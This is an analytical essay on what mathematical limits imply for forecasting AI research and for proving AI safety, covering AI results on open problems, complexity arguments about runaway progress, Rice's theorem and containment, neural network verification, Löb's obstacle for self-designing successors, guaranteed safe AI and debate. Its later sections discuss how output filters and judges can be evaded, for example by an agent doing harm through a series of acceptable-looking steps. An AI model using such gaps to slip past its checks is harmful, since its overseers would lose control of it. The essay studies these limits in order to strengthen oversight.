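*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) lists Gasarch's forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another ten to twenty years. He had long known about the obstacles but could not use them to estimate the date.

The other barriers have equally uneven histories. OpenAI's algorithm beat the limit of 2.3078 eleven years after Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved it. The parity problem has blocked a proof of the twin prime conjecture by sieves alone for more than 75 years, even though mathematicians know what sort of extra information they need. How long a problem stays open depends on how hard it is to find a method outside the excluded family, which a barrier theorem does not measure. For Landau–Siegel zeros, one such method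 needed little more than Masser's theorem from 1981 and some standard algebra.

Gasarch writes that we would really like to prove that known techniques cannot solve a problem, so that we need new ones. A barrier theorem does this only for a precisely defined family of techniques. He thinks ten years of failure by AI would probably not be a good substitute, because AI may never make all the connections between different parts of mathematics, and companies might stop working on such problems. A failed search also tests only the arguments the system tried, whereas Selberg's result covers every argument that relies on the same counts, including those nobody has thought of.

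## What the limits imply for forecasts of AI research capability

Forecasters can't derive dates from these limits, so they have to start from the record of problems AI systems have solved and those they have tried and failed to solve. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most in any earlier year was four. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

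### The record and its denominators

Progress used to be far slower. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used the proposal and resolution dates of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia to estimate that half of open conjectures are resolved within about 100 years. At the rate in djbinder's count, half of a list of open problems would be resolved in eleven months. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate. For example, people may be more likely to remember a conjecture that stayed open for a long time.

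Counts of solved problems leave out the failures. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 each but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500. If so, the success rate was 2%, and each solution cost up to $100,000, counting failures. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed a rate of 1% to 5%. It also reported that Noam Brown of OpenAI had mentioned failed attempts on the Millennium Prize problems. A few weeks later, OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

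The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 sets, published after its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of those attempted. The model had solved special cases of another 27%. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000.

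The 372 include 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models compared problems in pairs to rank them by importance, and ProofAtlas says the ranking is neither an expert consensus nor a forecast.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a carefully chosen set of open problems, which has numbered 50 since July 2026. Each comes with a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The claim that such a matrix exists is a Σ1 statement, so it has a proof if it is true. According to Understanding AI, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems by August, mostly less interesting ones.

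Epoch AI has changed its list of problems and how it scores them. It removed one problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed for its program to check. Removing problems that may have no feasible solution is sensible for a test, but it hides any limit on what AI can solve. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and recommended counting these as AI solutions if there are only two categories. It stopped displaying failed AI attempts in June.

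An earlier test, First Proof, consisted of ten research problems whose setters already had unpublished proofs. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of OpenAI's ten attempts were probably correct, and that experts found a mistake in one that the company had been confident about.

| Problems (2026) | Number | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February | 10 | at least 5 | at least 50% |
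| OpenAI's August results | about 500 (rumoured) | 10 | 2% |
| FrontierMath open problems, to August | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| ProofAtlas's top 500, October release only | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| djbinder's top 100, six months to December | 100 | 32 | 32% |

We can't read a trend from this table, because the rows measure different things. OpenAI's model spent the equivalent of a few hours on a typical result in October, whereas djbinder's count covers everything anyone achieved in six months. The First Proof problems all had proofs of reasonable length, so neither independence nor proof length could have caused a failure there.

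In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined lists of problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could do research, such as Hilbert's 23 problems and Ben Green's 100. Across five such lists, AI had helped solve three problems in 2026, which METR called weak evidence of acceleration. It found no such evidence in its data on matrix multiplication, where six improvements since 2010 had lowered the upper bound on the exponent by only 0.0024. In October, OpenAI lowered the bound by 0.12, about fifty times as much, in a single step.

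### How much a larger budget buys

Whether a system solves a problem depends on how much computation we let it use. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, defines p(T | B) as the probability that a given system proves a statement T within a budget B. The system's "horizon" is the set of statements for which this probability reaches some chosen level, such as one half. Gödel's letter to von Neumann was about how the computation needed for a search grows in the worst case, whereas Runge's definition describes what one actual system can prove within a given budget. Runge would measure the horizon with theorems that people have already proved and the system has not seen. All of these have proofs, so the measurement cannot show how many open problems have no proof.

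Suppose that a budget pays for k separate attempts and that each succeeds with probability q. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63% when q is 1%, but only 0.01% when q is one in a million.

The difficulty of open problems probably varies over many such scales. Suppose a list has ten equal groups of problems, where q is 1/10 in the first group, 1/100 in the second, and so on down to one in ten billion. With 1,000 attempts at each problem, a system solves about 27% of the list, including nearly all of the first two groups, 63% of the third and about 10% of the fourth. It solves 37% with 10,000 attempts and 47% with 100,000, so each tenfold increase in the budget adds about ten percentage points. A better model that makes each attempt ten times as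 likely to succeed has nearly the same effect, so we can treat it as an increase in the *effective budget*.

On this list, the effective budget would have to grow more than a thousandfold to produce a gain of 32 percentage points. Either AI systems improved by roughly that much in the second half of 2026, or many famous problems are closer together in difficulty than the example assumes.

If 1,000 attempts at a problem in this example have failed, the problem is probably in one of the harder groups, and another 9,000 attempts would have about a 14% chance of solving it. But the failures are weak evidence that no proof exists. Someone who had put the chance of this at 5% should raise it to about 7%. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because the attempts are not independent. A model that has overlooked an idea once is likely to overlook it again.

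### Why early success cannot reveal a ceiling

If every six months AI systems solve 32% of the problems still open on a fixed list, 46% (0.68²) will remain open after one year and 2% (0.68¹⁰) after five years.

Now suppose that nobody can ever settle 5% of the problems. To match the same result for the first half-year, the systems must solve 32 of the other 95, or 33.7%. If they solve that share of the remaining solvable problems every half-year, 47% of the whole list is still unsolved after one year and 7% after five.

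Suppose instead that every problem is solvable but some are harder than others. In each half-year, half of the problems each have a 60% chance of being solved, and the other half each have a 4% chance. The systems again solve 32% in the first half-year. The table gives the share of problems still open in each case.

| Time | Equal difficulty | Equal difficulty, 5% impossible | Two levels of difficulty |
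|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 1 year | 46% | 47% | 54% |
| 2 years | 21% | 23% | 44% |
| 5 years | 2% | 7% | 33% |

With 100 problems, chance would typically move the one-year figure by about five percentage points, so we could not tell 46% from 47%. After five years we might detect the difference between 2% and 7%, but only if we knew that all the solvable problems were equally difficult. In the last column every problem is solvable, yet a third are still open after five years. A forecaster who saw progress slow like this could easily mistake hard problems for impossible ones.

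The example relies on several other assumptions:

- The systems do not improve. If they do, the share of open problems falls faster in every column.
- The problems are independent of one another. In reality a single method can solve several, and the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis turned many conditional theorems into unconditional ones.
- A problem counts as settled if someone proves it, refutes it or shows that it is independent of ZFC. The continuum hypothesis would therefore count as settled. The 5% are problems for which nobody ever manages any of the three.
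- The list stays the same. Mathematicians keep asking new questions, and these may be harder or easier than the old ones.

The 5% figure is an illustration. The record so far is compatible with a ceiling of zero or 20%, but less so with the boldest forecasts. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that AI would solve about 99% of current questions by the end of 2026. djbinder's count is far below that, even among the most discussed problems.

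### Complexity theory and runaway progress

AI systems already help with AI research, so better systems might speed up the work of building their successors, and those might speed it up further. Some people have argued that complexity theory rules out such runaway progress. Computer scientist Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) includes this argument among several others. Even exponentially faster computers cannot keep up with problems whose required computation grows faster than exponentially, and no increase in speed makes an undecidable problem decidable.

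Exponential running time is already a severe obstacle. If an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps on a formula with n variables, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more variables in the same time. With the 1.307ⁿ algorithm for 3-SAT, it can handle about 26 more.

To apply this to AI research, we need to know how much harder each improvement is than the last. The writer Ramez Naam discussed this question in 2014. Let A be a system's ability, measured by how fast it does research, and let W(A) be the total research needed to build a system with that ability. The outcome depends on how W grows:

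- If W grows like the square root of A, progress accelerates so much that, on paper, A becomes infinite in a finite time.
- If W grows in proportion to A, ability grows exponentially.
- If W grows like A², ability grows by the same amount each year.
- If W grows like 2^A, progress slows almost to a halt.

Walsh's argument would need something like the last case. But nobody has shown that building a better AI system requires solving the hardest instances of an NP-complete problem, let alone an undecidable one. Dean and Naibo's argument about mathematics has the same gap between the worst case and the cases that matter.

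The writer Gwern Branwen answered arguments of this kind in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Among other things, he argues that an approximate solution is often good enough. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is NP-hard, but for a well-known test with 1.9 million towns, the best known route is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. We can also change the problem. A delivery company that can't find the best route for its vans could open another depot, which may save more than a perfect route would.

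Gwern also argues that a small advantage can be very valuable. A competitor with a 55% chance of winning each game against a rival wins the majority of a 1,001-game series about 99.9% of the time. An AI system would not need to solve exponentially larger problems than people can to outcompete them.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture means that, for some problems, it is also NP-hard to improve on the guarantees of known approximation algorithms. This is another worst-case result, however, and an algorithm may do much better on the cases that arise in practice.

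Gwern's reply defeats the argument from complexity, but it doesn't show that runaway progress will happen. Walsh also makes an argument from diminishing returns, which doesn't depend on a theorem about worst cases. Each improvement in AI may be harder to find than the last because researchers find the easy ones first. We need data on AI research to learn how quickly the difficulty grows.

### From proofs to AI research

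OpenAI's November proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 does not by itself imply faster language models, although they spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. The exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, and the algorithms that have lowered it since the 1980s are too slow at practical sizes to be useful. Asked about the practical implications of the October results, Aaronson (2026) answered in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of none and did not expect anyone to use the new Fourier transform algorithm soon. He does expect practical uses to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in all 372 sets of papers.

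Most AI research consists of changing something about a system's data, design or training and measuring the effect. Mathematics suits AI partly because a proof checker can definitively determine whether a proof is valid, using little compute. An experiment in AI research may take days on thousands of chips, and its result may not hold for larger models.

METR's data show a similar contrast. Reports of software vulnerabilities, which a program can often confirm quickly, rose sharply in 2026. The widely used tool cURL had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic progress. One was a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. AI had contributed five improvements, a fairly small share of the total. Another was the record time for training an image classifier, which an AI system had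 cut by about 23% from 2.59 seconds.

METR found this puzzling and suggested that people may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities, that AI may be worse at optimisation, or that AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret. The matrix multiplication data also showed no acceleration, and gave no sign of what would happen two months later. Forecasters should be similarly cautious about the other measures.

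A large improvement to one part of a process may have a small effect on the whole. METR quotes Google DeepMind's announcement that its system AlphaEvolve made an important matrix routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The routine therefore took up roughly 5% of training time, so making it instantaneous would have saved only that 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project spends 80% of its time waiting for experiments and 20% on reasoning and programming. An AI system that did the reasoning and programming instantly would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. A system that reasoned no faster but chose experiments so well that it needed only half as many would make the project about 1.7 times as fast.

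*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the second skill. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. In our example, this saving would make the project about 1.8 times as fast, or 2.9 times if the reasoning and programming also took no time. Efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. These results are better evidence about AI research than any number of theorems, although eight tasks are a small sample, and the researchers chose the questions.

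*Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough* (Jutla and Sharma, 2026) argues that reasoning from axioms is not enough even for mathematics. Searching for proofs can be infeasible even in decidable theories. In one theory of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, each alternation between "every set" and "some set" may add another exponential to the running time of the best-known procedure. The paper concludes that mathematicians depend on patterns from outside formal logic, above all from nature.

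Jutla and Sharma's main example is Joseph Fourier's work on heat. In 1807 Fourier claimed that any distribution of temperature, even one with sudden jumps, is a sum of sine and cosine waves. Joseph-Louis Lagrange objected that this was not rigorous. Fourier's equations agreed with experiments, and mathematicians had to develop new theories of functions and integrals to explain why his method worked. Jutla and Sharma infer that an AI mathematician needs a vast store of patterns from many fields, which large language models have. They think current models are good at recombining existing concepts but struggle to introduce new ones.

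The logical half of their argument is about the worst case, which is a familiar weakness. The historical half is more persuasive, but it relies heavily on one example, and they explain away apparent exceptions such as non-Euclidean geometry in a way that makes the thesis hard to refute. The results of late 2026 also count against the thesis. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis used a method from another part of mathematics, not from physics. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) still described even the most impressive AI contributions as applications of known techniques, but Moshkovitz saw a completely new construction in the October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

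Their argument is stronger for AI research. They recall that Johannes Kepler's best circular model of Mars's orbit differed from Tycho Brahe's observations by up to eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Kepler gave up the circle because he trusted the measurements, and reasoning alone could not have replaced them. Similarly, a lab cannot derive from axioms how a new training method will affect a large model. A better reasoner can learn more from each measurement, as TasteVal suggests, but still needs measurements.

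Researchers also have to choose which questions to ask. Tao (2026) compares mathematics to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Anyone can generate unlimited open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of π, but almost none would teach us anything. He worries that AI is using up the good problems faster than people can replace them. Testing AI on existing problems cannot show whether it can supply good new ones. Choosing well matters in AI research too, because a lab can test only a small share of the ideas its systems produce.

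### Rules for a forecaster

The table gives rough adjustments for each limit. They are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

| Limit | Estimate to adjust | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | Chance that a system can settle every mathematical question | To zero |
| Undecidability | Chance that it settles a particular famous conjecture | None |
| Independence | Chance that ZFC settles a question in number theory | Down by one or two percentage points |
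| Independence | The same chance for a question about arbitrary infinite sets | Down by tens of points in some fields |
| Proof length | Chance that a provable conjecture with a rich theory around it has a feasible proof | Down by a point at most |
| Proof length | The same chance for a finite question with little structure, such as chess | Down by half or more |
| Cost of search | Chance of a solution by a given date | Up by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in effective budget |
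| Barrier theorem | Chance that a method in the excluded family works | To zero, if the theorem's assumptions hold |
| Barrier theorem | Expected date of a solution by any method | Very little |

The adjustment for independence in number theory is based on the figure of about 1% for Erdős's problems. The adjustment is no lower because independence in arithmetic is hard to detect. For a typical famous conjecture in number theory, the logical limits together lower the forecast by at most about three percentage points. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how long the search will take.

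Barrier theorems hardly affect the expected date. Fortnow and Aaronson know the barriers around P versus NP equally well and still make opposite forecasts.

Forecasters should rely on hardness assumptions more cautiously than on theorems. Three of the four popular assumptions that AI settled in October 2026 were false. This overstates how unreliable they are, since AI may find it easier to discover a faster algorithm than to prove that none exists. But when the only evidence for an assumption is that people have failed to find an algorithm, 95% confidence is too high. Forecasters should also ask whether a new algorithm would matter for inputs of practical size, since the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis do not.

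The worst-case theorems should not change the estimated chance of runaway progress in AI research in either direction. A forecaster should instead estimate how much time a lab spends on reasoning, on programming and on waiting for experiments, and calculate the overall effect of speeding up each part. If an AI system proved P ≠ NP next month, that would be strong evidence about its ability to reason, but in a project that spends 80% of its time waiting for experiments, faster reasoning and programming could still save at most 20% of the total time. A result like TasteVal's for tasks in which the system also chose the questions should change the forecast much more than the proof would.

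## What can and cannot be proved about the behaviour of an AI system

People will want to know how new AI systems behave before relying on them. An AI system is *aligned* if it does what its designers intend. Tests can check alignment only on the inputs that someone tried, whereas a proof could cover every input. Several authors argue that computability theory rules out such proofs of alignment, usually on the basis of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

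### Rice's theorem

The theorem is about properties that depend only on a program's outputs and not on its code, such as "never outputs a password". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program has it. The proof uses the halting problem:

1. Consider a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose it lacks the property. (If it has the property, we swap "has" and "lacks" throughout.) Let G be a program that has the property.
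2. Given any program p and input x, we build a program Q. It first runs p on x and ignores the result. It then does whatever G would do with Q's own input.
3. If p stops on x, Q gives the same outputs as G, so it has the property. If p never stops, Q runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property.
4. An algorithm that recognised the property would therefore tell us whether p stops on x, which no algorithm can do in general.

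*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a "judge", a program that accepts or rejects an AI system's output for a given input. No algorithm can determine, for every AI system, whether the judge would accept all of that system's outputs.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) drew a stronger conclusion. It assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, so containing it would require predicting what arbitrary programs do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, replies that engineers study particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and designers can build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. Even *On Controllability of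 AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about any particular system, just as Matiyasevich's theorem does not rule out settling any particular equation. Suppose a system accepts inputs of any length and always answers within a set time. The claim that the judge accepts all its answers is then a Π1 statement, which could be true and have no proof in ZFC. If the inputs instead have a maximum length, a finite check settles the claim, so it cannot be true but unprovable.

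### Building systems that are easier to check

Melo and colleagues conclude that we should build AI systems from parts that already have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. They would also require every system to stop after a set number of steps, because an output cannot be evaluated until the system produces it.

Their simplest design is a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed output the judge is known to accept. The proof that the user always receives an output the judge accepts takes one line, because either the judge accepted the original output or the user received the replacement. It applies to every AI system that always stops, however complicated.

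Knowing that a program always stops is not enough to make its other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. A program that checks Goldbach's conjecture for a given even number always stops, but nobody knows whether any even number would make it report a counterexample. We also need a limit on the inputs, or a design like the filter's, for which one argument covers every input.

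Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also warn that a judge that evaluates single outputs gives no guarantee about an agent that acts in a loop. Such an agent could do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that considering only finite machines does not help. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify safety across all finite hardware, but accepts that we can in principle check any one finite system. However, Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, is about an unlimited range of statements, and we can still prove particular ones. The one-line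 proof about the filter, for example, already covers every machine that runs the filter correctly.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can predict, for every system, whether its next change to itself will preserve a safety property, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. This conclusion does not follow, because a system that replaced its neural network every day but always kept the filter would have a lasting guarantee.

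### Why checking a neural network is NP-complete

For finite systems, the obstacle to proof is the amount of computation required. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so an exhaustive check would have to cover about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that language models in use accept inputs of limited length and calculate with limited precision, so the amount of computation needed to check them is more relevant than Rice's theorem.

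Researchers have mostly studied this cost for networks of *ReLUs*, or rectified linear units. Each unit adds up earlier values multiplied by fixed weights, adds a constant, and then replaces a negative result with 0. The weights and constants are the network's *parameters*. Changing one sign in an example from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gives a network with one input x, two ReLUs and the output

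max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. A quick method is to calculate limits for each unit separately. Both ReLUs give values between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2, which is not good enough. The method overlooks the fact that the two ReLUs cannot both be large at once. We therefore split the problem into two cases:

- If x is at least 0, the second ReLU gives 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1.
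- If x is at most 0, the first ReLU gives 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

A property of a ReLU network holds if it holds for every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Within each combination the network is linear, and linear problems are easy to solve even with thousands of variables. But a network with n ReLUs can require checking up to 2ⁿ combinations.

Katz and colleagues showed that we cannot expect to avoid this growth in general. Their question is whether any input within given limits leads to an output within given limits. If the second set of limits describes a failure, a "yes" answer means that the network can fail. We can turn any 3-SAT formula into such a question:

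1. Each variable x of the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1, and "not x" becomes 1 − x.
2. For a clause "x or y or z", the network calculates 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z). This is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
3. The network adds up these values, and we require the total to equal the number of clauses.
4. To exclude fractions, the network also calculates x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable, and we require the result to be 0. This expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

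A suitable input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. (The fourth step differs from the one Katz and colleagues published, which allows every number between 0 and 1 and so excludes nothing.) According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one layer.

The question is also in NP. As evidence for a "yes" answer, we can list which ReLUs output 0, which leaves a linear problem that a program can solve quickly. Katz and colleagues had proposed using the input itself as evidence, but they didn't show that a short enough one always exists. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies the missing bound on the input's length.

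Proving a network safe means proving that no input makes it behave unsafely. If NP and coNP differ, then whatever proof format we choose, some safe networks have no short proof of safety. Even a superhuman prover could not find a short proof for those networks, but the theorem does not show that the networks people train are among them.

For transformers, the kind of network behind language models, the worst case may be harder still. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given transformer encoder accept. The problem is undecidable for idealised transformers. It becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, but in some settings it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if P = NP.

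Agarwal combines NP-hardness with an argument about testing to show that no fast procedure can certify every aligned system and no others. Suppose a system outputs 1 when its input is greater than θ and 0 otherwise, and we call it aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two values, so a finite set of tests may not distinguish them. But anyone who can read θ can compare it with 0.05. The testing argument therefore limits what can be established by testing a system from outside, but does not apply to proofs that use the system's parameters.

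### What verifiers can handle

Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each had 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible cases. For 42 of the networks, they proved that throughout a certain range of speeds and positions, the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Together, the 42 proofs took less than eight hours and needed only about 52,000 splits, because the method could leave most ReLUs unsplit.

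Verifiers have since improved a great deal. An annual competition had 16 sets of problems in its main track in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 24 in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives examples from 2026.

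| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The drone's motion is stable within a certain region |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is suitable throughout a range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every colour value by up to 1/255 does not change the label |
| Power grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | The predictions break physical limits by no more than a set amount |
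| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Small changes to chosen colour values do not change the label |

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Like most of the leading programs, it calculates limits for the whole network and splits the problem into cases where those limits are too loose. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers developed it over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

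Even neural networks of modest size can be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably resistant to small changes in the input image. In 2,994 of 60,000 tests on these networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds.

A verifier's "safe" verdict is also less certain than a Lean proof. The organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, they do not yet require a checkable proof. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) therefore sets out to verify the actual code, using test networks of up to 170,000 parameters. Moving the whole problem into a proof assistant is also difficult, and Daggitt (2026)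 warns in a talk that just writing the network down in one may crash it.

The image problems concern small changes to one given picture. Nobody has formally defined a cat, so no verifier can prove that a network recognises all cats. This difficulty is greater for language models. Even a verifier that could handle billions of parameters would need an exact definition of, say, helping someone commit a crime.

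### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An AI system that designs its own successor has to decide whether to trust it. Suppose system A acts only after proving, in some theory T, that the action is safe. It designs a faster system, B, that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. A can prove that B will do only what T proves to be safe. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A also needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe".

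A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents A from proving this principle in general. If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S. We can derive this from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Let T* be T with the extra axiom that S is false.
2. T* proves that T does not prove S, since otherwise S would be true.
3. If T does not prove S, then T* is consistent, because a contradiction in T* would give a proof of S in T. T* can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
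4. By Gödel's second theorem, T* is inconsistent. T therefore proves S.

So A can prove the principle for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe. That defeats the purpose of a successor that can think of actions A has not considered. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013, in the paper that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announces. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" if it creates successors like itself, in a repeating pattern. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of limited length, so the finite memory of real systems does not by itself remove the obstacle.

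One way around the obstacle is to give A a stronger theory than B's, with an axiom that whatever B's theory proves is true. Ten successive axioms of this kind allow ten generations of successors, but each generation has a weaker theory than the one before.

Alternatively, B could send A a proof before each action. A can check the proof and accept it as its own, without assuming anything about B's other proofs. However, A, or at least its proof checker, must stay in place permanently. This arrangement resembles Melo and colleagues' filter, and it suits designers who already trust T. Löb's theorem does not prevent people from trusting a theory that cannot prove its own reliability, as mathematicians trust ZFC.

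A third approach replaces proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their own design. This guarantee is weaker than a proof, and small risks add up over many replacements.

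The obstacle arises only when B's safety depends on the truth of what B will later prove. If A can show from B's construction that B is safe, for example because a fixed filter blocks dangerous actions, A does not need the principle that Löb's theorem rules out.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general, three-part plan for using proofs in AI safety. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

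Suppose a warehouse cart must never be moving within 2 metres of a person. In our world model, people move at no more than 2 metres per second, and the cart stops within one second of braking, after travelling at most 1 metre. If the cart brakes as soon as anyone comes within 5 metres, the distance can shrink by at most 3 metres before it stops, so the cart meets the specification. If someone runs towards it at 4 metres per second, the proof is still valid, but the cart may hit them.

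No proof can rule out such errors in the world model. The proposal therefore relies on a cautious model, which need not be complete. We could assume that people move at up to 12 metres per second, faster than anyone on record over a full sprint, but the cart would then have to brake when a person was 15 metres away and might hardly move in a busy warehouse. For a system that gives advice to millions of people, it is unclear what a cautious but useful model would look like.

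Writing the specification is a second difficulty. Our rule for the cart does not forbid blocking a fire exit. Engineers can add the missing rules for a cart because it can do only a few things. A general-purpose AI system can do harm in far more ways, and nobody has a formal definition that covers them. The plan is therefore more promising for systems with narrow tasks. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a competition involving such systems, in which programs verify neural networks together with a mathematical model of the machine each network controls.

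Probably no one could verify a large language model directly, either. Designers may not need to if the model only proposes actions and a much simpler program checks each one against the specification. The model would have to supply a proof with every proposal, and the system would do nothing when the model could not find one in time.

A superhuman prover would mainly contribute to the verifier. It could find proofs that current programs miss, and we would not need to trust it because a small independent checker could confirm them. It could also help engineers redesign a system so that a short proof exists. For the other two parts, it could derive consequences, for example that our rule allows the cart to block a fire exit. People would still have to decide whether that matters, and someone would have to measure how fast people move in the warehouse.

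## Which alignment problems stronger theorem-proving would help

A better theorem prover would help directly only with alignment questions that have exact statements a proof could settle, such as whether certain rules for a debate between AI systems reward honesty. Research on debate and on "heuristic arguments" has produced several such statements. Other questions call for experiments, such as whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive on a standard test. Nobody has managed to state some questions exactly, including what we want a system to be aligned to.

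### Debate

People cannot reward an AI system for good answers if they cannot tell which answers are good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other while a person judges, in the hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose the judge can check whether one number is prime but cannot count the primes up to a million. One debater, Alice, claims there are 78,500, but the true number is 78,498.

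1. Alice has to state how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong.
2. The other debater, Bob, points to a half with a wrong figure. Alice splits that half in the same way.
3. After about 20 rounds a single number is left. The judge checks it and finds that Alice's last claim is false.

If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no wrong figure to point to.

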